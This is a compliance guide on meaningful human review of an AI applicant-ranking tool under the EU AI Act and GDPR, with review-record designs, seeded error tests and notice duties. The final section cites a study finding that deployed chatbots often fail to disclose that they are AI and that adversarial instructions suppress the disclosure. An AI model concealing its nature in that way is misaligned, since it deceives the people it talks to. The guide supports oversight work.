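A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as searching a crowd for a wanted person's face. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Each person needs their own record, completed before they see the other's result, because two signatures on one form would not show that they checked separately.

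Article 22 of the GDPR generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Rejecting a job applicant can have such an effect. The article makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. The AI Act requires providers and deployers to arrange human oversight whether or not the GDPR prohibition applies. Because the quality of the human review determines whether that prohibition applies, a review that exists only on paper can breach both laws.

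The Court of Justice interpreted the prohibition broadly in its SCHUFA judgment (C-634/21) of 7 December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. It argued that it only supplied a score and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. It did not specify how much reliance meets that test.

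The facts differ because the chain runs the ranking tool itself, but the reasoning is relevant to any recruiter who lets a score determine the outcome. Suppose the tool labels 30 of the 160 applicants for the store manager's job "high fit", and the recruiters invite ten of those 30 and nobody else. The recruiters chose among the 30, but the tool may in effect have rejected the other 130.

### What regulators regard as meaningful review

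On 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a shift from a general prohibition to a more permissive system based on safeguards. People affected by a solely automated decision can obtain information about it, make representations, contest it and have a human intervene. But Huq (2026) points out in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that these safeguards do not apply once a person is meaningfully involved, even if AI materially influences the outcome. Employers therefore have an incentive to describe a superficial review as meaningful.

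The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, explains the test in draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM). According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point when this can still affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have discretion and authority to change the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
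- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision

The reviewer should do this for every decision about a person. Ad hoc spot checks are not enough, because the decisions nobody checks have no human involvement. Designing the system or entering the data does not count as human involvement either. The ICO also tells organisations to record how the reviewer was involved. The consultation closed on 29 May, and in *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, the ICO still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

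The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, is more specific about working conditions. In the consultation draft of *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), it asks how many cases reviewers handle a day, what they see first on the screen and whether they feel free to contradict the algorithm. It stresses that these questions are not a checklist. The final version appeared in July 2025 and, according to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025), also covers people, technology, design, process and governance.

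Both regulators give an example about lateness. The ICO accepts a warning as a human decision if an HR manager issues it after reviewing data from the clocking-in system. In the Dutch example, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, but the reviewer notices that the worker had a dentist's appointment that day. A manager who looked only at the clocking-in data would have missed this. The Dutch authority warns that a decision may still count as solely automated if reviewers cannot consider facts outside the system.

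### Records for competence, authority and time

Most of these tests concern the recruiters' general situation, so the chain can document them once and update the records when something changes. Only two rows in this table need a new record for each applicant:

| What the chain has to show | Basis | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters understand the tool and its limits | AI Act, Arts. 14 and 26(2); ICO draft | Training record with date, tool version and answers to practice cases |
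| They could make the decision without the tool | Art. 26(2); Dutch draft | Recruitment experience and qualifications |
| They may overrule it | Art. 26(2); both drafts | Appointment letter, account permissions, examples of overrides that took effect |
| They have enough time and support | Art. 26(2); Dutch draft | Applications and review hours per recruiter per week; named contact for questions |
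| They can stop the tool | Art. 14 | Written instruction; date and result of the last test |
| They considered the relevant facts | Both drafts | Review record |
| They decided before the decision took effect | ICO draft | Times of the decision and of the rejection email |

The **appointment letter** can fit on one page. It names the recruiter, the tool and the jobs she covers, and gives her the power to "invite or reject any applicant, whatever the score, without a manager's approval". It also states when she should stop using the rankings and whom she should call. She must also be able to use this authority in the software. In another Dutch example, a manager sees at once that an alert about poor performance concerns the wrong employee, but has never received instructions for correcting the system. The chain should therefore have each recruiter change a ranking during training and keep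 a copy of the result.

**Workload figures** need to show the busiest weeks as well as the average of 18 applications a day per recruiter. If a national advertising campaign brings in 900 applications in one week, each recruiter has to review 60 a day, which would take ten hours at ten minutes each. An inspector who saw only the annual average would miss this overload. The chain could delay some decisions, bring in trained colleagues or record that reviews were shorter that week. The Dutch authority sets no minimum time per case because the time needed depends on the decision.

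Some decisions require more expertise than one person has. For example, a hospital doctor may understand the patient but not the algorithm. The Dutch authority suggests using a team in such cases. The record should then show who assessed which part.

### A review record for one applicant

The log entry for applicant A-7Q4M refers to review record RR-2431. A useful record would contain much more than the earlier note "score too low":

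| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Applicant and log entry | A-7Q4M; 2028-002431 |
| Reviewer | Named recruiter, account R2; authorised to decide on store jobs |
| On screen at first | CV 88213, application form, job advert 5190 (version 2); score, rank and label hidden |
| First judgement | 28 April 2028, 10:10, UTC+2: do not invite |
| Reason at that point | Six years as deputy manager, but answered "no" to the question about managing a budget, which the advert requires |
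| On screen afterwards | Score 71; rank 38 of 160; no "high fit" label; comment "two-year employment gap" |
| Final decision | 10:13: do not invite |
| Final reason | Requirement 3 (budget experience) not met; career break disregarded |
| Time with application open | Nine minutes, six of them before the score appeared |
| Escalation | Comment on the career break sent to the HR systems manager |
| Rejection email | 28 April 2028, 15:00, UTC+2 |

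When the applicant complains in November that the tool marked her down for looking after her children, the chain can show that the recruiter had decided before seeing the score, and had done so because the applicant lacked budget experience. This does not settle the case, because that reason would look like a pretext if the chain invited other applicants who also lacked budget experience.

The escalation matters even though the recruiter disregarded the comment, because the tool may be penalising career breaks elsewhere. The HR systems manager can check this with the paired CVs that the chain used before introducing the tool. If the test confirms this, the chain may have to suspend the tool.

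The order of applications can also reveal the ranking, so hiding the scores achieves little if the tool places the best-scoring applicant at the top. In an alphabetical list, the people at the top may receive more attention. The chain therefore shows recruiters the applications in random order until they have made their first judgements.

### How much to record, and when

**Every case or a sample.** The ICO's draft rules out reviewing only a sample of decisions as a way of making every decision meaningfully human, but it leaves room for keeping detailed records of only a sample of reviews. Suppose a full record like RR-2431 takes two minutes to write and a short one takes 30 seconds. Full records for all 12,000 applications would take 400 hours a year. Full records for a random fifth and short ones for the rest would take 160 hours, or about 15 minutes per recruiter per working day.

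A short record still needs the first judgement, the final decision and a specific reason, because any rejected applicant might complain. The software should request the longer explanation only after the final decision. Otherwise, recruiters might take more care with the cases they know someone may check. Requiring a full record whenever a recruiter departs from the ranking would make agreeing with the tool quicker than disagreeing, so a tired recruiter with 20 applications left might agree to save time.

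**Free text or fixed reasons.** Fixed reasons are quick to enter and easy to count. The chain can see, for example, that one recruiter rejects far more people for "insufficient experience" than her colleagues do. But if the real reason is not on the list, the record may not show it. Free text can capture an unusual case, though it takes longer and may include unnecessary details about an applicant's health or family. The chain uses both. Recruiters select the requirement that the applicant did not meet and, in a full record, add a sentence about the evidence. That sentence proves little unless it is specific to the applicant.

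If a recruiter's judgment is recorded only after they see the AI output, the record cannot show whether they agreed with the tool or gave in to it. The Dutch authority describes a reviewer who interviews a candidate and finds her leadership skills lacking, but begins to doubt this because an algorithm has given her a 9 based on her cover letter. The authority suggests having reviewers make several decisions before they see the algorithm's output and then comparing the results.

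The objection to having recruiters judge every application first is that it removes much of the time saving. The ranking becomes a second opinion that may help them notice someone they overlooked. The chain can accept the lost time because it already claims that its recruiters read every application. An employer that bought the tool so that recruiters could skip most CVs cannot work this way, but it would also struggle to show that anyone had reviewed the skipped applications.

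A recruiter who changes her mind after seeing the score may be showing automation bias, or the tool may have found a qualification she missed. Her final reason should therefore name the fact that changed her mind, not just the score.

**Surveillance of staff.** Review records also show how fast each recruiter works and how often she disagrees with the tool. These are personal data under the GDPR, and national law may require the employer to consult workers' representatives before collecting them. The records can also discourage reviewers from disagreeing with the tool. The Dutch authority warns that reviewers may hesitate to challenge an algorithm if their employer holds them responsible for wrong decisions. A recruiter may think it safer to agree with the tool if she knows that her manager receives a weekly list of her overrides.

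The chain records when an application was open but not keystrokes or images of the screen. Managers normally see figures for the whole team, and the head of recruitment can look up an individual recruiter's times only to investigate a complaint or a suspicious pattern. The chain does not use the figures for pay or performance reviews. These limits make it harder to spot a careless recruiter quickly, but they give the others less reason to write their records to impress the manager.

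### Records that look better than the review

**Default approvals** can record a decision that the recruiter never made. For example, the software might preselect "confirm" and save it when she moves to the next applicant. A button that confirms 50 rejections at once has a similar effect. The software should leave the decision blank until the recruiter chooses, and log whether a person or the system filled in each field.

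Copied reasons are easier to find. Suppose recruiter R2 confirmed 60 rejections between 16:40 and 16:52, all with the sentence "profile does not match requirements". That is 12 seconds per application, too short to read a CV and a form. A long time is much weaker evidence that a review took place, because an application can stay open for nine minutes while the recruiter is on the phone. The chain should also turn off any function that uses AI to draft reasons, because otherwise the record would contain the software's explanation under the recruiter's name.

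Review records can look flawless even when the reviewers have no real power. If recruiters moved 40 applicants onto the interview list against the ranking, and the head of recruitment then removed 34 of them without giving reasons, the records would show 40 overrides, but only six would have had any effect. The review record should therefore link to the outcome. Pressure can also come earlier. In a Dutch example, an insurance intermediary instructs both its algorithm's designers and its reviewers not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. An inspector would find that instruction in emails or targets, not in the review records.

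The law firm DLA Piper recommends recording and analysing overrides and using patterns of disagreement to improve monitoring and training. The override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change or reject, can reveal sudden changes. But a rate of 2% could mean that the tool is good or that nobody is checking its outputs, and deployers can find out which only by running a test with known errors.

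### Reviews that courts and regulators examined

The best-documented case of nominal review concerns Uber, which closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. The drivers argued that software had made the decisions. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber replied that the software only flagged possible fraud and that two members of its risk team made the final decision. Internal protocols also required them to analyse other facts.

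The Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's account of a thorough investigation by a specialised team, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*. But on 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that, for three of the drivers, Uber had not shown that the review was "much more than a purely symbolic act" (translation from WageIndicator's *April 2023*). Uber had not explained how the employees influenced the decisions. The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a driver after an initial block and based its decision on that conversation.

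The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before it closed his account, which the court regarded as sufficiently plausible evidence of human intervention. Human review does not always require an interview. A recruiter, for example, can review a CV properly without calling the applicant. But the interview, unlike the protocols, was a specific event in this driver's case. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a Dutch case note on the judgments, explains that the person who intervenes must also be authorised and competent to change the decision.

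In August 2026, the Dutch authority imposed a much larger fine on Uber, €824,990,000, for automated decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French data protection authority, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention", so the case is less useful as a guide to reviews that took place only in name. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* notes that Uber has appealed.

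Uber disputes part of the facts and told Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that its policies include human reviews. It says it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. A company could easily keep a full review record for each driver in a group that small, and those records would be much stronger evidence than a policy.

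The Dutch tax administration, the Belastingdienst, had a similar problem with proof. After SCHUFA, the government asked the data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, about tools that select tax returns and benefit applications for checks. The authority responded with *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024). It later asked the Belastingdienst to provide a plan by 1 December 2025 for testing its selection tools against the legal requirements. In its response, the Belastingdienst listed the authority's concerns, including that meaningful human intervention did not always follow a selection, or that the Belastingdienst had not yet been able to demonstrate that it did.

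Weak review also seems to be a problem in recruitment. The ICO studied how more than 30 employers used automated decisions and found that they often relied on recruitment tools without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*. These employers were not necessarily typical, so the finding doesn't show how common the problem is across all recruitment. But it gives regulators good reason to ask for individual review records when an employer says that a person makes every decision.

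## Testing whether human review catches errors

Review record RR-2431 shows when and why a recruiter rejected an applicant, but not whether she would have noticed if the tool had misread the CV. The supermarket chain needs a test with planted errors to find that out. Article 26 of the AI Act does not require such a test, so an employer can keep flawless review records for years without learning whether its reviewers catch errors.

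### Green's criticism of oversight rules

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green objects that all 41 assume people can oversee algorithms, while most research suggests people cannot do so reliably.

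Research has found that some reviewers trust algorithms too much and others override them too often. London police officers who checked facial recognition matches judged them correct three times as often as they actually were. Judges in several US jurisdictions frequently overrode an algorithm's recommendations to release defendants, which inflated detention rates. Green argues that requiring human review can do harm, because it reassures the public about a faulty algorithm and shifts blame from the managers who bought it to the official who signs the decision.

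Green mentions an exception, a child welfare office in Pennsylvania whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes the research as mixed, which seems fairer in light of later studies. However pessimistic one is, Green's main demand still applies. Before a public body adopts an algorithm for important decisions, it should produce evidence that the planned oversight works. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine similarly wanted the AI Act to require tests of human oversight.

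### Recruiters and bankers with a biased assistant

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran one of the largest experiments on whether human review catches errors. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, which recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each of them chose between two applicants twelve times, based on gender, age, nationality, education, income and an interview score. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well or repaid a lot.

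One group of 460 decided without AI. Another 474 saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 saw grades from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told both AI groups which kind of model they had, and warned the group with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not help much. Participants were just as likely to follow the discriminatory model as the fair one. Participants without AI tended to favour women, but those using the discriminatory model tended to favour men. The fair model reduced gender bias but not nationality bias.

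Even when the model graded one applicant two points higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, so blind obedience does not explain these results. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe their participants as averse to algorithms. An employer whose recruiters rejected 45% of recommendations this clear would appear to have very active oversight, yet the discriminatory model still shifted participants' choices against women. The experiment was simpler than real hiring, since participants saw six characteristics instead of a CV and little money was at stake.

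In another experiment, cited in *BiasLab* (2026), people followed biased advice much more closely. Those given recommendations from a racially biased AI chose its favoured candidates up to 90% of the time, while people without AI chose equally across groups. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. An employer therefore cannot assume that a figure from somebody else's experiment applies to its own recruiters.

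### Errors that reviewers missed

Several medical studies resemble the test deployers need to run, because the researchers knew in advance which outputs were wrong. In PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, including four that contained errors. On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician corrected all four. Most of the physicians still found the drafts helpful.

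Training reviewers does not seem to stop them from missing AI errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They diagnosed six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Physicians with unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, while those whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether the physicians would have done better on their own. But the results suggest that a certificate from an AI course is weak evidence that an overseer will notice a wrong output.

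Experience gives reviewers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% with correct suggestions to 19.8% with wrong ones among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

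People can also reject a wrong answer without finding the right one. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants who saw a language model's two most likely answers adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. When they rejected a wrong suggestion, they gave the correct answer only 28.9% of the time. The chain should therefore check both whether a recruiter overrode a ranking and what she then decided.

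*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) looked for the causes in a randomised experiment with 2,784 people. Participants checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports, but the researchers had written the figures and planted errors. Participants flagged fewer figures if they had to enter the correct value for each one. This supports the chain's decision not to require a longer explanation from recruiters when they disagree with the tool than when they agree. Participants sceptical of AI missed fewer errors but also changed more correct figures. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference.

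### Reviews that improved the result

Human review has helped in some settings. *For the record*, a review of speech technology in healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions were harder to find, because nothing on the page draws attention to a missing sentence. A recruiter has the same difficulty when an AI tool's summary leaves out a candidate's qualification.

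The best evidence from recruitment comes from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies handled by Jobindex recruiters between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, the recruiters could look at a list of candidates recommended by AI or skip it and search the database themselves. The paper divided the share of available women whom Jobindex contacted by the share of available men it contacted, so 1 means parity.

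| How Jobindex chose the candidates | Women-to-men ratio |
|---|---|
| The AI's top candidates, without human review (hypothetical) | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who checked the list and then searched as well | 0.854 |

The recruiters decided when to check the list, often depending on how difficult the job seemed. Part of the difference between 0.813 and 0.854 may therefore come from the jobs rather than from whether recruiters checked the list. A comparison within the same vacancies avoids this problem. Where recruiters checked the list, the AI's top candidates had a ratio of 0.710, and the candidates they contacted from it had 0.791. The recruiters improved the balance, although the ratio doesn't measure whether they contacted the most suitable people.

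The design of the review also matters. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 physicians received ChatGPT's recommendations, half of them wrong. One group also saw how accurate ChatGPT generally was and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on ratings from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be small or substantial.

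It can also help to show reviewers the AI's recommendation only after they have formed their own view. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which both laypeople and physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first. The chain already hides the score at first, but it still needs to test whether this works with its own staff and tool.

### Two teams with the same override rate

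The override rate does not by itself show that human review catches errors, because a reviewer can raise it simply by disagreeing more. Deployers may be drawn to it because software can calculate it automatically. Some regulators' guidance has also encouraged its use by warning that a decision may count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often, as Green points out.

Suppose that 5% of the tool's 12,000 rankings, or 600, are wrong, meaning that they put a suitable applicant too low or an unsuitable one too high. The other 11,400 are sound. The recruiters override 360 rankings, a rate of 3%. This could be the work of a fairly careful team or of one that picks 360 rankings at random:

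| | Team A (careful) | Team B (random) |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 360 | 360 |
| Override rate | 3% | 3% |
| Wrong rankings caught | 240 of 600 | About 18 of 600 |
| Hit rate | 40% | 3% |
| Sound rankings wrongly overridden | 120 of 11,400 | About 342 of 11,400 |
| False-alarm rate | About 1% | 3% |
| Wrong results after review | 480 | About 924 |

The **hit rate** is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers catch, and the **false-alarm rate** is the share of correct outputs that they override. The last row assumes that reviewers replace every wrong ranking they catch with a correct decision. Team A misses 360 errors and adds 120 of its own, which leaves 480, compared with 600 without review. Team B misses 582 and adds 342, which leaves 924, so the applicants would have been better off without any review.

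The override rate hides this difference because it mixes the two other rates. If *p* is the share of wrong outputs, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

override rate = *p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *f*.

For Team A, this is 0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.0105, or about 3%. For Team B, it is 0.05 × 0.03 + 0.95 × 0.03, also 3%. Many other combinations give the same result. With 600 errors and 360 overrides, the hit rate could be anything from zero, if every override was a mistake, to 60%, if every override was justified. In reality, the chain does not know *p* either.

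Even a low false-alarm rate can cancel the benefit of review, because sound rankings are much more common than wrong ones. Review reduces total errors only if *p* × *h* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *f*, where *p* is the share of rankings that are wrong, *h* is the hit rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate. When 5% of rankings are wrong, the hit rate must be more than 19 times the false-alarm rate. A team that catches 40% of errors would add more errors than it removed if it wrongly overrode more than 2.1% of sound rankings. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* warns that reviewers sometimes introduce errors into accurate outputs.

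This calculation gives all errors equal weight, which the chain may not accept. Inviting an unsuitable applicant wastes an hour of interviews, while rejecting a suitable one may deprive that person of a job. The chain should therefore count the two kinds of error separately.

The chain can estimate the false-alarm rate without planting anything. A second recruiter who does not know the first one's decision can re-examine all 360 overridden applications in 60 hours, at ten minutes each. Missed errors are much harder to find this way. Team A's 360 misses are among 11,640 accepted rankings, so a random sample of 500 would contain only about 15 of them and take 83 hours to check.

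### Planting known errors

In a **seeded test**, the chain adds cases with known errors to the recruiters' normal work. If the chain adds 100 such cases and Team A catches 40, the team's estimated hit rate is 40%, with a 95% interval of about 31% to 50%. Team B would catch about three, with an interval of roughly 1% to 8%. The intervals do not overlap, so the test can tell the two teams apart even though their override rates were identical.

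A 95% interval allows for luck in the choice of cases. If the chain repeated the test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Larger tests give narrower intervals:

| Errors planted | Errors caught | 95% interval for the hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 22% to 61% |
| 100 | 40 | 31% to 50% |
| 400 | 160 | 35% to 45% |

The chain needs about four times as many cases to halve the width of the interval. A test with 100 planted errors is enough to distinguish careful review from random overrides, but often too small to measure an improvement. Suppose the recruiters catch 40 of 100 errors before a training course and 50 of 100 different ones afterwards. The 95% interval for the change runs from about −4 to +24 percentage points, so the course may have had no effect. Figures for individual recruiters are even less certain, because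 each of the three would see only about 33 planted errors.

The chain must not change a real applicant's score for the test. If the recruiter missed the error, that person might lose the job. It can protect applicants as follows:

1. Someone outside the recruitment team writes invented applications and records the correct decision for each one before the test starts. The most realistic errors are ones the tool has made before, transferred to an invented CV.
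2. The vendor provides a test mode that displays the chosen wrong score. The contract already allows the chain to submit invented CVs, but it may have to negotiate this function separately.
3. The software calculates real applicants' ranks without the test cases, blocks all emails to invented applicants and removes them before the chain fills any interview places.
4. The test manager keeps a list of the test cases that the recruiters cannot see. The chain subtracts these cases from its monthly totals and from the count of applications that it compares with the log.
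5. After each round, the recruiters learn which errors they missed. If a planted error resembles one the tool really makes, the chain looks for real applicants whom it may have affected and reviews their applications again.

Reviewing 100 test applications takes about 17 hours a year. The chain should spread them over quiet and busy weeks, since a test in a quiet August is weak evidence of how well recruiters catch errors in a week with 900 applications. It tells recruiters and their representatives that tests take place, but not when. Knowing this may make recruiters a little more careful, in which case the measured hit rate would be slightly higher than the rate without testing.

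The share of planted errors also matters, because reviewers who often meet errors may begin to look for them. In one group of the trial with ChatGPT, half of the recommendations were wrong, and in the mammogram experiment, 30% of the later suggestions were. The chain has only 100 test cases among 12,000 real applications, which barely changes how often its recruiters encounter an error.

The choice of test errors can affect the result more than the reviewers' skill does. Participants in the experiment by Beck and colleagues caught 82% of the spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of the figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the rules of the task. If the recruiters catch 80% of obvious errors and 31% of difficult ones, a test with 80 obvious and 20 difficult errors would give a hit rate of about 70%,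 while a test with 20 obvious and 80 difficult errors would give about 41%. The chain should therefore set the mix of errors before the test, preferably based on the errors it has found in real use, and report the results for each type separately.

Because recruiters make a first judgement before they see the score, the test can also show where review fails. Suppose all 100 invented applicants deserve an interview but have scores that are far too low. The recruiters first decide to invite 70 of them, then reject 30 of those after seeing their scores, which leaves 40 invited. The wrong scores account for 30 of the 60 missed errors, and the chain might reduce that number by hiding the scores. The recruiters rejected the other 30 applicants before seeing a score, so they may need clearer job criteria or more time.

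No law sets a minimum hit rate. A result of 40% shows that the recruiters don't just approve everything, but also that they miss six out of ten errors. The chain should set its own minimum before the test and record what it did if the recruiters fell short. An authority may well be less troubled by a poor result that led the chain to reduce workloads and test again than by no test at all.

### When the right answer is disputed

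Seeded tests require known correct answers, which hiring decisions often lack. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives the example of a system that scores recorded job interviews and might score an applicant below their actual suitability. But an employer never observes how well a rejected applicant would have done the job.

Even two careful people may disagree about the same output. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), two evaluators independently judged 60 outputs of an AI system and agreed on 83.3% of them. Chance alone would have produced agreement on about 74%, because both evaluators must have favored the same verdict. The study's kappa value, which corrects for chance and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.359. If the chain's experts disagreed on 17 of 100 test cases and the chain adopted one expert's answers, a recruiter who agreed with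 the other expert could be counted as missing 17 errors.

The chain can avoid most of this by planting factual errors. The tool might overlook a forklift licence that the job requires and the CV clearly lists, or credit a candidate with six months as a deputy manager instead of six years. Three experienced recruiters from another department judge each case without seeing the score, and the chain keeps only the cases on which all three agree. It records how many it discarded, because a large number may mean the job criteria are unclear.

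This makes the test fairer to the recruiters but narrower. It measures how well they catch clear mistakes, but discrimination often goes unnoticed in cases where reasonable people could decide either way. The standard may also be in dispute. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that an overseer who has to protect applicants' fundamental rights must consider EU non-discrimination law, which depends heavily on context, and is not bound by the statistical definition of fairness that the provider chose. Nobody then knows what the unbiased decision would have been, which makes it difficult to say whether automation bias influenced a particular decision.

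For such questions, patterns across many applicants are more useful than single answers. The chain used paired CVs to test the tool for bias against career breaks. It can show the same pairs to its recruiters, with and without the tool's score, and check whether they invite applicants with career breaks as often as those without. The chain does not need to know whether either applicant in a pair deserves an interview. Bias audits similarly compare selection rates among real applicants.

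### What nine seconds per review can prove

Review time is easier to measure than a hit rate because the software already records it. If a team of recruiters reviews 12,000 applications a year at an average of nine seconds each, the reviews take 30 hours in total. At ten minutes each, they would take 2,000 hours. An inspector could reasonably conclude that the recruiters did not read most of the CVs, and that a notice promising a careful individual review was wrong.

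The average does not prove that every review was superficial. The recruiters could have spent ten minutes on each of 150 applications and a second and a half on each of the others. They might also have read the CVs in a program the timer did not cover. The chain should check the distribution of times and what the timer measures before drawing conclusions about anyone. The average also does not show how many decisions were wrong, because quickly approving a sound ranking still produces a sound result.

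A long review does not guarantee a correct decision. Participants in the experiment by Beck and colleagues spent an average of 55 seconds on a figure whether they judged it correctly or not. Before adjustment for age, attitudes to AI and other factors, total time had almost no correlation with accuracy. After adjustment, people who spent longer on the task tended to be more accurate, but they also wrongly changed more correct figures. Requiring recruiters to spend at least five minutes on each application could therefore help them catch more errors but also raise their false-alarm rate.

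Review times are more informative when combined with a seeded test. Suppose the recruiters catch only two of the 30 planted errors they review in under a minute (7%), but 38 of the other 70 (54%). Unless the errors in the short reviews were harder to catch, the chain has good reason to send every review of less than a minute back for a second look.

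## Notices and explanations for the people affected

The supermarket chain has to tell applicants that AI helps to rank them, and it can promise them only as much human review as its review records support.

### Who gets a notice, and when

Four provisions of the AI Act require notices to people who deal with an AI system or are subject to one. The Article 26 dates in the table are for Annex III systems.

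| Provision | Who must inform | Whom | Of what | Latest time | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art. 26(7) | Employer | Workers' representatives and affected workers | That a high-risk system will be used on the workers | Before first use | 2 December 2027 |
| Art. 26(11) | Deployer | People about whom the system makes or helps to make decisions | That they are subject to the system | Not stated | 2 December 2027 |
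| Art. 50(1) | Provider | People who interact directly with the system | That they are dealing with AI | First interaction | 2 August 2026 |
| Art. 50(3) | Deployer | People exposed to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation | That the system is operating | First exposure | 2 August 2026 |

The affected workers at the chain are mainly employees who apply for promotion through the ranking tool. The tool does not rank the recruiters who operate it, but the chain informs them too because the software records their work. Article 26(7), as published by the European Commission, also refers to national rules and practice on informing workers, which may require earlier notice. An intranet message is not enough if 3,000 of the chain's 9,000 employees have no account, so the chain adds the notice to payslips. It also keeps the dated letter to the workers' representatives.

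Article 26(11) also covers systems that only assist with decisions, so the chain must notify applicants even though recruiters have the final say. The article doesn't specify when applicants must get the notice. The chain tells them before they apply, because a notice in the rejection email would leave them no chance to ask questions before the decision.

The candidate-search tool is harder to give notice about because it filters people who may never have visited the chain's website. The chain can inform those it contacts in its first message, but it has no obvious way to reach the people the tool filtered out. Article 26(11) makes no exception for them. The chain should ask the vendor whether the sites that supply the profiles can display a notice, and record what remains unsolved.

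Article 50(3) would apply if the chain installed cameras that sorted customers by age to choose advertisements. In a similar case, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) suggest a visible notice at every entrance. The duty also covers later analysis of recordings, and children must be informed too. The AI Act does not require the notice to explain why the system is used, but data protection law requires that information. Systems that the law permits for detecting or investigating crime are exempt, subject to safeguards. A notice does not make a prohibited use lawful, so the chain could not lawfully use emotion recognition on its staff just by putting up a sign.

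### Chatbots and agents

The chain bought its applicant chatbot, so the vendor must build in the notice telling applicants they are dealing with AI. According to the European Commission, an organisation that develops a chatbot in-house and puts it into service under its own name is the provider, even if it is a public authority, so it must build in the notice itself. The chain would also become a provider if it retrained the vendor's chatbot and launched the result under its own name. Even with a bought chatbot, the chain should check that its website doesn't hide the vendor's notice.

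Providers do not have to tell people they are interacting with AI if this is obvious, but the Commission limits this exception to cases with "almost no doubt left". The exception does not cover a chatbot open to the general public, though it may cover an internal assistant for trained staff.

One prominent notice before the conversation is usually enough, but riskier contexts, such as financial advice or complaints handling, are likely to need reminders. The chatbot must also say it is an AI whenever someone asks what it is. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) found that deployed AI systems did this unreliably and that adversarial instructions easily suppressed the disclosure. The tests used single questions in English. The chain could ask its chatbot "Are you a person?" in several ways and languages after each update and keep the answers, but a fixed banner is safer than relying on the model.

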